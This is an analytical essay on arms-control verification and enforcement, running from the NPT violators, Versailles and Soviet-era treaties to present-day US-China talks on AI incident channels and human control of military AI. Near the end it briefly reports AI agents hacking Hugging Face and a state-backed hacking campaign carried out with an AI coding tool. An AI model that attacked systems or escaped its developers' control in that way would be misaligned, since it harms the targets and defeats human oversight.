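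The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In 1992, after a revolution, Romania reported its former dictator's small plutonium experiment. Syria had secretly built a reactor with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in 2007. Taiwan and South Korea also did weapons work after ratifying the treaty, and stopped under American pressure without a formal finding of breach. In total, there are eight known cases among about 190 members, or roughly 4 per cent.

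The figure makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because most of those members never wanted a bomb. If 30 of them were ever seriously tempted, the eight that sought one would be more than a quarter of that group. Nobody knows how many were tempted, since a government that considered a bomb and dropped the idea may have left little evidence.

The count also leaves out states that have not been caught. In 1990 the board had never found a member in breach, yet Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all had secret work under way. North Korea's was the only programme that inspectors were first to discover. A lost war exposed most of Iraq's programme, exiles and spies exposed Iran's, and Libya confessed after a ship was seized. If exposure depends this much on luck, some programmes have probably gone undetected, although small and unsuccessful ones would be the easiest to miss. The Additional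 Protocol should have made detection more likely since 1997, at least in the states that accept it.

### Delay and prevention

An agreement can delay a bomb without preventing it, and the four cases provide much clearer evidence of delay than of prevention. Pakistan is a useful comparison because it never joined the treaty and Khan sold versions of its centrifuges to three of the four countries. The starting dates below are approximate, since governments often start weapons programmes gradually.

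| Country | Serious effort began | First bomb | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan (never a member) | 1972 | Able to build one by the mid-1980s | About 13 years |
| North Korea | About 1980 | Tested in 2006 | About 26 years |
| Iraq | About 1981 | None; programme ended in 1991 | 10 years without success |
| Libya | 1970s | None; programme ended in 2003 | About 30 years without success |
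| Iran | 1985 | None known by late 2026 | 41 years without a known bomb |

The treaty explains only part of the difference. Pakistan badly wanted the bomb after losing a war to India in 1971, and the United States was lenient with it in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Libya lacked skilled people. Israel bombed Iraq, and saboteurs damaged Iran's centrifuges with a computer virus. Iran may also have decided to stop just short of a weapon, in which case its 41 years don't measure how long the work takes. North Korea may have been able to build a crude bomb some years before it tested one.

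But some of these other obstacles depended on the treaty. Suppliers had a reason to refuse exports to a member suspected of cheating, and the Security Council could cite Iran's broken commitments when it imposed sanctions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical study also suggests that membership reduces the pursuit of weapons, though by less than its headline figures indicate.

Delaying a weapons programme can prevent a bomb when something else ends the programme before it succeeds. Libya's programme ended because its leader changed his mind, and Iraq's ended because of a war that Saddam started for other reasons. If Iraq's programme had been five years further along in August 1990, Iraq might have fought that war with a nuclear weapon. A delay can also be wasted, as in North Korea, where other governments gained years but the same family stayed in power and still wanted a bomb.

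### What the positions can claim

North Korea is the best example for sceptics such as Dodge. It joined the treaty, received aid while it was cheating, and left when membership no longer suited it. It also left a compliant state at a disadvantage, which is hard to find in the biological case. South Korea gave up its own weapons programme in the 1970s, partly because of an American security guarantee that it still has, and now faces a nuclear-armed neighbour without a bomb of its own. Sceptics can add that force, or the fear of it, played some part in ending the Iraqi and Libyan programmes.

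Iran's authoritarian government stayed within the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States withdrew from it. This fits badly with Dodge's argument that democracies keep their agreements while closed governments cheat. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so the United States broke no treaty by leaving. Iran still lost what it had been promised in return for complying.

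Chayes and Chayes attribute most violations to ambiguity and weak administration. That could explain how the 180-day rule let Iran build Natanz in secret, and perhaps why Iraqi officials didn't carry out Saddam's orders, but it can't explain warhead drawings or hidden plutonium. Downs and colleagues' theory fits the cases better, since the known violators are among the few members from which the treaty required a great deal.

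These cases most strongly support the view that monitoring and penalties can restrain a government that wants to cheat. The evidence comes mainly from Iran between 2016 and 2018 and from Iraq's reactor fuel, which Saddam left alone until he expected a war. In both cases inspectors would have noticed a violation quickly and the government had something to lose. Where inspectors weren't looking, as with Iraq's electromagnets and Libya's centrifuges, the treaty did little more than make the work slower and more expensive. North Korea is the exception, because inspectors caught it early but its leaders apparently judged, correctly, that they could survive whatever other governments did in response.

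## What other states did after they found a violation

North Korea built its bomb even though inspectors had caught it cheating early on. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had described the problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought the disarmament debate focused on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts his argument that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that expects to head off the reaction or live with it.

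### Why a violator might not fear detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, Iklé listed four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further.

He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Sanctions might frighten a cautious government more than an adventurous one. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured state might find other policies more promising than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

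Restoring the military balance has a different weakness, which is that it only takes away what the violator gained. Suppose a hidden arsenal is worth 100 to the violator if nobody reacts, and nothing if the other side restores the balance. The violator can then expect to gain from cheating even if the chance of a response is 99 per cent. If the response instead imposed a loss of 300, the violator could expect to lose once the chance of a response passed 25 per cent. Iklé therefore wanted punitive measures, mainly a lasting rise in military spending that could leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

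Iklé's argument is too pessimistic about treaties that both sides value. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the end of a treaty is itself a penalty, because the violator loses what it was gaining from the deal. Iklé's argument applies best to a government that gains little from the other side's restraint and so has little to lose when the treaty collapses.

Iklé called punishing a violation a "double sacrifice" for the injured country, which has to pay more for defence and risk a faster arms race. A democratic government needs public support for that, and he thought the public would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that by 2001 many of America's allies doubted its evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He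 suspects that some allies also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. In treaties with many members, most are in no danger from any particular violator. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members in Iraq's.

The weak responses to Syria's gas attacks and North Korea's plutonium fit Iklé's pessimism, though Iran lost oil revenue and later its enrichment plants. Major powers are more difficult to punish than any of these countries, so disputes among them are a harder test of enforcement.

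### Versailles

Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. The Allies then undermined them by requiring a German liaison committee, whose first head was a general strongly opposed to the treaty. According to Koch and colleagues, liaison officers delayed inspectors, often citing safety, and the Germans almost always had warning of supposedly surprise visits.

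Germany complied most when the Allies threatened to occupy its territory. At a conference in the summer of 1920, the Allies set new deadlines for shrinking the army and ending conscription, and the German government quickly met most of their demands. A year later Britain and France threatened to occupy the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, and a new German government accepted their terms. These threats were punitive in Iklé's sense, since occupation would have left Germany worse off than before it cheated.

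Britain and France did not keep up this pressure, because they wanted different things. France wanted a permanently weak Germany. Britain worried more about German communists, the Soviet Union and an overly powerful France, and many in London thought the treaty was too harsh. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, but because of unpaid reparations. Germany responded by shutting out their inspectors for most of the year.

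In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and still had too much equipment. The Allies, who had hinted that they would leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if disarmament was satisfactory, stayed another year. But in October 1925 Germany signed the Locarno treaty, which guaranteed its western borders, and the Allies withdrew in January 1926 with most of the violations unresolved. That December the former head of government Philipp Scheidemann described the evasions in parliament, including secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies had long known nearly all of this except the Soviet cooperation. The inspectors went home the following month, and the League of Nations, which took over responsibility, did nothing.

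The Allies therefore failed mainly by not responding to violations, and less by not detecting them. There is decent evidence that inspections still made cheating harder. Krupp, the largest German arms firm, had moved some of its work to Sweden and the Netherlands, and its secret designers called their tanks "tractors". After 1927 the design bureau moved back to the firm's main complex in Essen, and production of banned weapons began to speed up. Poverty also constrained Germany. Koch and colleagues point out that Weimar Germany could not have afforded its pre-war forces even if the Allies had not interfered.

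Hitler at first hid his rearmament, then announced it in March 1935 with plans for an army of 500,000 men, five times the limit. Britain, France and Italy protested, and two months later Britain signed the naval agreement that let Germany build submarines. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France would act only with Britain, which was unwilling. Historians think a French or British advance would have succeeded quickly, but the French greatly overestimated the German army. Hitler was by then hiding the army's weakness, whereas Weimar had hidden its strength.

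Firmer enforcement in the 1920s would also have been risky, because punishing a divided government can strengthen the faction that most wants to cheat. British officials feared that a long occupation would bring down the German republic. They were probably right that it would weaken the republic, but they expected communists to benefit, and the far right eventually took power.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

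During the ABM Treaty negotiations, the Americans thought an illegal early-warning radar was very unlikely because they would almost certainly detect it. Such radars took five to seven years to build, longer than any other part of a nationwide missile defence, so finding one early would give the other side time to react. The Soviet government decided in 1979 to build one near Krasnoyarsk anyway. The radar had two buildings, one of them over 80 metres tall, and American intelligence found it in July 1983, perhaps two years after work began.

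Soviet negotiators said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But its face pointed towards the horizon, where an incoming missile would appear, and it could not scan overhead. Former Soviet officials have since said that a lawful site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have meant building on permafrost far from good transport. They said the leadership chose a cheaper place and expected Washington to treat it as a technical violation. Some Pentagon officials thought the site suited a nationwide missile defence, but the CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main job was early warning.

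American officials mostly repeated their objections to the radar, in the treaty's own commission, in annual reports to Congress, and in ministerial and presidential meetings. They refused to accept anything short of dismantling it, but they imposed few penalties. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, and would continue its missile-defence and modernisation programmes. He was responding to Soviet violations in general, and he wanted those programmes anyway. Koch and colleagues found no sign that senior officials considered economic sanctions. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance an essential condition for new agreements, but he signed the INF Treaty that December.

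The Soviet government gradually demanded less in return for giving up the radar. In 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 it offered to remove the equipment, but leave the buildings, in return for an American promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. It then suggested turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar was a clear violation. He said the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth, which is hard to believe, since in November 1987 he had co-signed a memorandum on how to negotiate over the radar.

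The American demand barely changed over those six years, so the firmness that Koch and colleagues credit can't explain why the Soviet Union gave way in 1989 and not in 1984. The political change in Moscow that Dodge emphasises explains the timing better, because Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over his generals. But he had been in power for four and a half years by then, and a less stubborn American government could have accepted any of his earlier offers. The Soviet Union would probably have kept the radar without Gorbachev, and American persistence is probably why he gave up the buildings too.

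The United States also had leverage because he wanted START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. In August 1988 it said it could not conclude the treaty while the radar existed. This threat required less of Washington than Iklé's punitive measures, since it only had to withhold a new agreement, but it would have had little effect on a government that didn't want one.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

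When the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, it did not name the missile. Russia said it did not know which one the Americans meant. After American officials identified it in late 2017 as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres, the minimum range the treaty banned. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed journalists the missile's launch canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres.

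According to Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, Russia had disguised the violation by testing the missile in two ways. The treaty let a state test sea- and air-launched missiles over any distance from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test alone might have looked lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

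Russia charged in turn that American armed drones were really cruise missiles, that the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests had banned ranges, and that the missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The complaint about the launchers was the most serious, because ships fired Tomahawks from a closely related launcher. Washington replied that the version in Romania lacked the equipment to fire them. No evidence comparable to the 9M729 tests supports the Russian charges. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises American policy but still concludes that Russia was probably violating the treaty and the United States probably was not.

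The Obama administration said it was considering economic and military responses, but took no public action. The Trump administration began developing a nuclear-armed missile for ships and submarines, partly in response, and suspended the treaty in February 2019. Russia then suspended it too, and the treaty ended that August.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that withdrawal was a poor remedy because it let Russia lawfully build as many of the missiles as it liked. In Iklé's terms, withdrawal restored the situation without a treaty but did not punish Russia. It also did not restore the balance quickly, since the United States had no such missile in service and could only test an improvised one sixteen days later. Withdrawal makes more sense as a response to China, which the treaty had never bound and which had built hundreds of missiles in the forbidden range. The United States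 first deployed a new launcher of this kind abroad in 2024, to the Philippines.

### One government and two treaties

While Russia was violating the INF Treaty, it was complying with New START. American officials told the Senate in 2018 that Russia had met the treaty's limits by that February's deadline, and the State Department's 2020 report again found it in compliance. Russia had the same president for almost all of this period, so a general tendency to honour or break promises can't explain the difference. The two treaties differed in how easily Russia could cheat and in what it stood to gain.

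| | INF Treaty after 2001 | New START, 2011 to 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections | None | Up to 18 a year, plus data exchanges every six months |
| What Russia could gain by cheating | A type of missile that China and other neighbours already had | More warheads in an arsenal that could already destroy the United States |
| What Russia could lose if the treaty ended | A ban on American ground-launched missiles, but none on those at sea or in the air | A cap on American warheads, many more of which were in storage |
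| Russian conduct | Probably in violation from about 2008 | Within the limits |

Since inspection and military interest both favoured compliance with New START, the comparison can't show which mattered more, but later events help a little. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly. But the department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits. So Russia stayed at or near the limit for almost five years without inspectors, which suggests that inspections were not the only thing that had held it back. It may have wanted to keep the American arsenal capped, expected satellites to notice a big increase,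 or had no use for more warheads.

Russia's record on promises without verification is similarly mixed. In 1991 and 1992 American and Russian leaders announced separate cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any verification. Russia kept some ground-force warheads that it had promised to eliminate. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that Russia had ignored the cuts and expanded its short-range nuclear forces (The Washington Times, 2026). But the Federation of American Scientists cites statements by American officials indicating that Russia's stock of these weapons fell by more than a third between 2009 and 2019.

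Whether a government intends to comply therefore seems to depend largely on the particular agreement. Gorbachev's government is an even clearer example, because it was destroying missiles under the INF Treaty while running an illegal biological weapons programme. A record of cheating is still useful evidence because it shows that a government will cheat when the terms are tempting enough, and a government with a clean record may never have faced such terms. But past cheating is a poor guide to whether the same government will keep a treaty with better inspections and less to gain from cheating.

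The Trump administration made a different argument in 2018, saying that signing new agreements with a state that was violating several old ones would show that violations had no consequences. This could be true even if Russia would have kept the new agreement. But refusing to sign also gives up whatever the new agreement would have achieved. The United States would have given up the benefits of the INF Treaty if it had rejected the treaty because of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

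### How New START ended

Russia refused to let New START inspections resume in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and in early 2023 the United States formally found it in breach. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said Russia would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and the talks included France and Britain, but that it would keep to the treaty's central limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to gain leverage over American aid to Ukraine. If so, the attempt failed, because the aid continued.

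In 2023 the United States responded in kind by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but it did not add warheads. This denied Russia the same kind of information it was withholding, while leaving the limits in place. The response resembled the milder penalties that Egel and Vaynman recommend, but it did not restore inspections.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never formally accepted. The day after the treaty expired in February 2026, DiNanno said the government had not accepted because the treaty did not cover China, which he expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, or Russia's short-range weapons and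 its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. He said the United States could now redeploy warheads from storage.

Most of these reasons concern what New START left out, and would have applied even if Russia had complied fully. So the American government was mainly rejecting a treaty it no longer liked, and only partly punishing a violation. China has shown no interest in joining limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

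On 12 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. Lewis and Stein (2026) also mention reports, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August without formal talks. A source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Putin said that the Shenzhen declaration, which set no date for its promised dialogue, would not force countries to comply (Reuters, 2026, *Trump,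 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

New START's expiry should eventually show how much the treaty constrained the two countries, because their arsenals can now grow without its limits. Ten months is too short to judge. Lavrov's promise also complicates the comparison, since Russia may still be holding back in return for American restraint. Without inspections and data exchanges, outsiders will find it harder to count either side's warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads. If she is right, the treaty was restraining Russia more than its American critics thought.

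### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A government that no longer wants to obey a treaty can also withdraw. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was long over, and the last American compliance report on the treaty had raised no concerns about the conduct of Russia and the other Soviet successor states.

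Within days of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's end in June 2002, builders broke ground in Alaska for interceptor silos that the treaty would have forbidden there. So the treaty had been constraining the United States, even under a president who disliked it. This fits Dodge's claim that democracies seldom cheat. But the United States also had less reason to cheat, because it could leave without facing sanctions or attack. Weimar Germany could not lawfully leave the Treaty of Versailles, and a non-nuclear state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives others strong reason to think it wants a bomb.

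Lawful withdrawal is better for the other party than secret cheating because it comes with a warning. The warning helps only as far as the other party can act on it, and Russia could not build a comparable missile defence in six months. It declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which had never entered into force.

Leaving also had a disadvantage that took much longer to appear. In 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, among other weapons, presenting them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built them anyway, since its designers had their own reasons to want new projects. But DiNanno cited both the missile and the torpedo in 2026 when he explained why the United States would not keep to New START's limits.

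## What the United States and China have agreed on AI and why each doubts the other

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons, so they lack the decades of kept and broken treaties by which Washington and Moscow could judge each other. By December 2026 they had no binding agreement on AI. They have made a statement about nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue and promised a channel for warnings. American officials also describe an understanding about military decisions, but the official Chinese account does not mention it.

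### The promises so far

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes these words from the White House summary of their meeting. The statement is political and provides no way to check either country's command systems. Neither government is known to have wanted a computer to make that decision, so the promise was probably shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms.

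The dialogue and the warning channel date from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, after which each government published its own list of results. In item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to establish an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American fact sheet has nearly the same sentences but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The wording is so close that officials probably negotiated it, but it commits neither country to limit any AI system.

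Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the AI dialogue between the two countries would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans overseeing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The next round was due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after his speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would follow an alert.

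Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

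Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, saying that it covers "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, looser version, a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose every target.

| Promise | Published text | Binding? | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | A sentence in a summary of the meeting | No | None |
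| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Matching items in two separate lists | No | None |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Matching items in two separate lists | No | None; no public definition of an incident |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No agreed text; Bessent's account | No | None |

Promises this vague are hard to break. A government that plans to cheat would lose nothing by making them and would do little harm to a government that believed them. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of AI power. The sceptics worry mainly about a possible next step, an agreement that limits how powerful AI systems can become.

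### Why American sceptics expect China to cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge extends her case against arms control to AI, writing with Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind. They expect American companies to obey any treaty because the law would make them, but expect Communist Party members to make sure that nobody in China obeys it.

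In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI. If both countries stopped improving their models, that gap would remain. If only the United States stopped, China would catch up in about eight months. A freeze would therefore help China catch up only if China cheated and the United States took most of a year to notice or respond.

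Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China plans to cheat is indirect. They say China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape enforcement, and their examples of broken arms-control agreements come from Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union. How a government treats trade agreements is some guide to how it will treat others, but not a very good one, since Russia kept New START while it was probably violating the INF Treaty. They also cite Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool in 2025 to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. The campaign is good evidence of hostile aims, but there was no agreement on AI for it to break.

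Instead of relying on a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise, which would not require China to be honest. Estimates they cite suggest the American advantage in these inputs might last five to ten years. But export controls also need policing against evasion, which by their own account the United States currently does rather poorly. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

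McGuire led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He says that when the two countries held official AI talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He was close to the events, but he also favours much tighter export controls. Chinese diplomats might also complain about the controls even if their government took AI safety seriously.

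Dodge and Hochberg describe a China that is eager to sign agreements because it won't be bound by them, while McGuire describes one that is extremely unlikely to accept any meaningful limit and has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. These accounts don't quite match, since a government confident that it could cheat successfully should be happy to sign. They could fit together if Beijing wants international AI bodies and loose principles but no hard limits, which is roughly how it has behaved. China would then be difficult to negotiate with, but it wouldn't necessarily be insincere about the agreements it signed.

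McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. The word is less sinister than it sounds in English, since Chinese officials also use it for campaigns against corruption and for ordinary diplomacy, and the army's standard phrase for getting ready for war is "preparation for military struggle".

According to McGuire, the strategists have also argued that Soviet concessions in arms-control negotiations weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. This is close to Dodge's view that treaties weaken the side that keeps them. A strategist who believes this about his own country has a reason to avoid signing, but he is also assuming that a treaty would bind it. If he expected his country to cheat, he would worry less about concessions. The writings are therefore better evidence for McGuire's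 claim that China is reluctant to accept limits than for the claim that it would sign and break them.

McGuire's remaining explanation is that China never had a Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements on nuclear risk. But in 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders feared a nuclear attack and left Beijing for the provinces. The scare helped push Mao towards the United States but produced no arms control. So a crisis over AI might not affect Beijing the way McGuire hopes.

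### China's record on arms control

McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms-control commitments "poor". The record is certainly mixed, but much of it consists of accusations that nobody has been able to settle.

The best-documented case is nuclear. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear states, so its recent build-up breaks no numerical limit. But the treaty forbids it to supply specialised nuclear equipment for use outside international safeguards. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, for a laboratory that inspectors could not visit. China maintained that it had kept its obligations. The United States accepted that senior leaders might not have known of the sale, and in May 1996 China promised not to help such facilities again. The sale is not in serious doubt, and it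 is hard to reconcile with the treaty. China reportedly gave Pakistan more damaging help in the early 1980s, including a bomb design, but it had not yet joined the treaty.

China has also given up nuclear business under pressure. In 1997 it promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran and dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant there. In return, the United States activated an agreement that let American companies sell reactors to China. Iran built the plant itself from Chinese designs, so the promise mostly delayed Iran, but the bargain did change China's behavior.

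China told the OPCW that it had once run a small chemical weapons programme and had dismantled it, and inspectors verified the destruction of its former production sites. The United States says it can't certify Chinese compliance because of military research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. China denies any violation. Such research can have medical or defensive purposes, and no member has demanded a challenge inspection to determine what this research is for.

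In 1993 the United States wrongly said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present and found none, but the United States did not apologise.

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and says it has never had a biological weapons programme. American officials think it had an offensive programme and are not sure the programme ended. The State Department lists these doubts as "concerns", not as a violation. Without inspectors, China could not easily clear itself.

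The newest accusation is about nuclear testing. China announced a moratorium after its last declared test in July 1996 and signed the global test ban that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban, which is not in force. In February 2026 DiNanno, the American under secretary of state, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the global monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. But the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a much smaller test.

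A promise about hacking may be a closer precedent for AI than any of these. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw Chinese break-ins fall, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. As with the currency rules that von Stein studied, it is hard to tell how much of the early decline the promise caused. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China was violating the agreement, which China denied. The agreement had no inspectors and no agreed way of proving who was behind an attack.

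This record justifies caution about promises that nobody can check. It is much weaker evidence of how China would behave under strict limits with inspectors, because China has never accepted such limits on its main weapons.

### Why China doubts American promises

Chinese officials have seen the United States leave agreements that other countries were keeping. President Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was a party. China also publicly opposed the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, although Washington had much better grounds for leaving that one. Even if withdrawal is lawful, a government deciding whether to make a concession will care how long the other side is likely to stay in the agreement.

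American policy on AI has changed quickly too. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. By September 2026 the same administration was proposing to China a system of safety warnings. Chinese officials may welcome the latest change but wonder whether it will survive the next election.

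Export controls are the more immediate grievance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on advanced chips, this time including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. American agencies had also accused six Chinese companies in September of systematically copying the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called this groundless, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

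A limit on AI could look to Beijing like another export control. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms have. A freeze at current levels would make the American lead permanent, and inspectors would help to enforce it. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty over a similar inequality. Beijing could more easily accept equal ceilings well above China's present level, but those would let China catch up, which McGuire and Dodge want to prevent.

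Chinese state media and commentators are suspicious of the talks themselves. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway, which it did. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies even at this early stage. A Chinese official who read those remarks would have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the next meeting.

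Some in China are more optimistic. Xi said in Washington that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But officials can express optimism without committing to much, and Beijing has reason to sound like the more reasonable party.

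### Cooperating without trust

The two governments can cooperate in some ways without believing each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel requires only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable, not that they have "strategic mutual trust" beforehand. If a criminal group used an AI model to attack banks in both countries, each government would gain by warning the other.

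This works only while the two governments' interests overlap. A government whose own hackers had caused an incident would probably keep quiet. A government might also hesitate to report that one of its companies had lost control of a model, because that would reveal a weakness. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned of that incident anyway, but the next one might happen inside a military laboratory, where it could be kept secret.

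A crisis channel also works only if both governments answer it. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the AI channel is within easy reach but that the two sides might not use it effectively. He also pointed out that it leaves out the companies, which would often be the first to know about an incident.

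Lonergan thinks the two countries should treat such measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the danger of accidental escalation. Talks that stop short of a treaty need no Senate vote or inspectors, and they can continue after a failed meeting. Avoiding a treaty also weakens Dodge and Hochberg's objection, because the asymmetry they describe depends on American law forcing American companies to obey a treaty, and no court will enforce a fact sheet that way.

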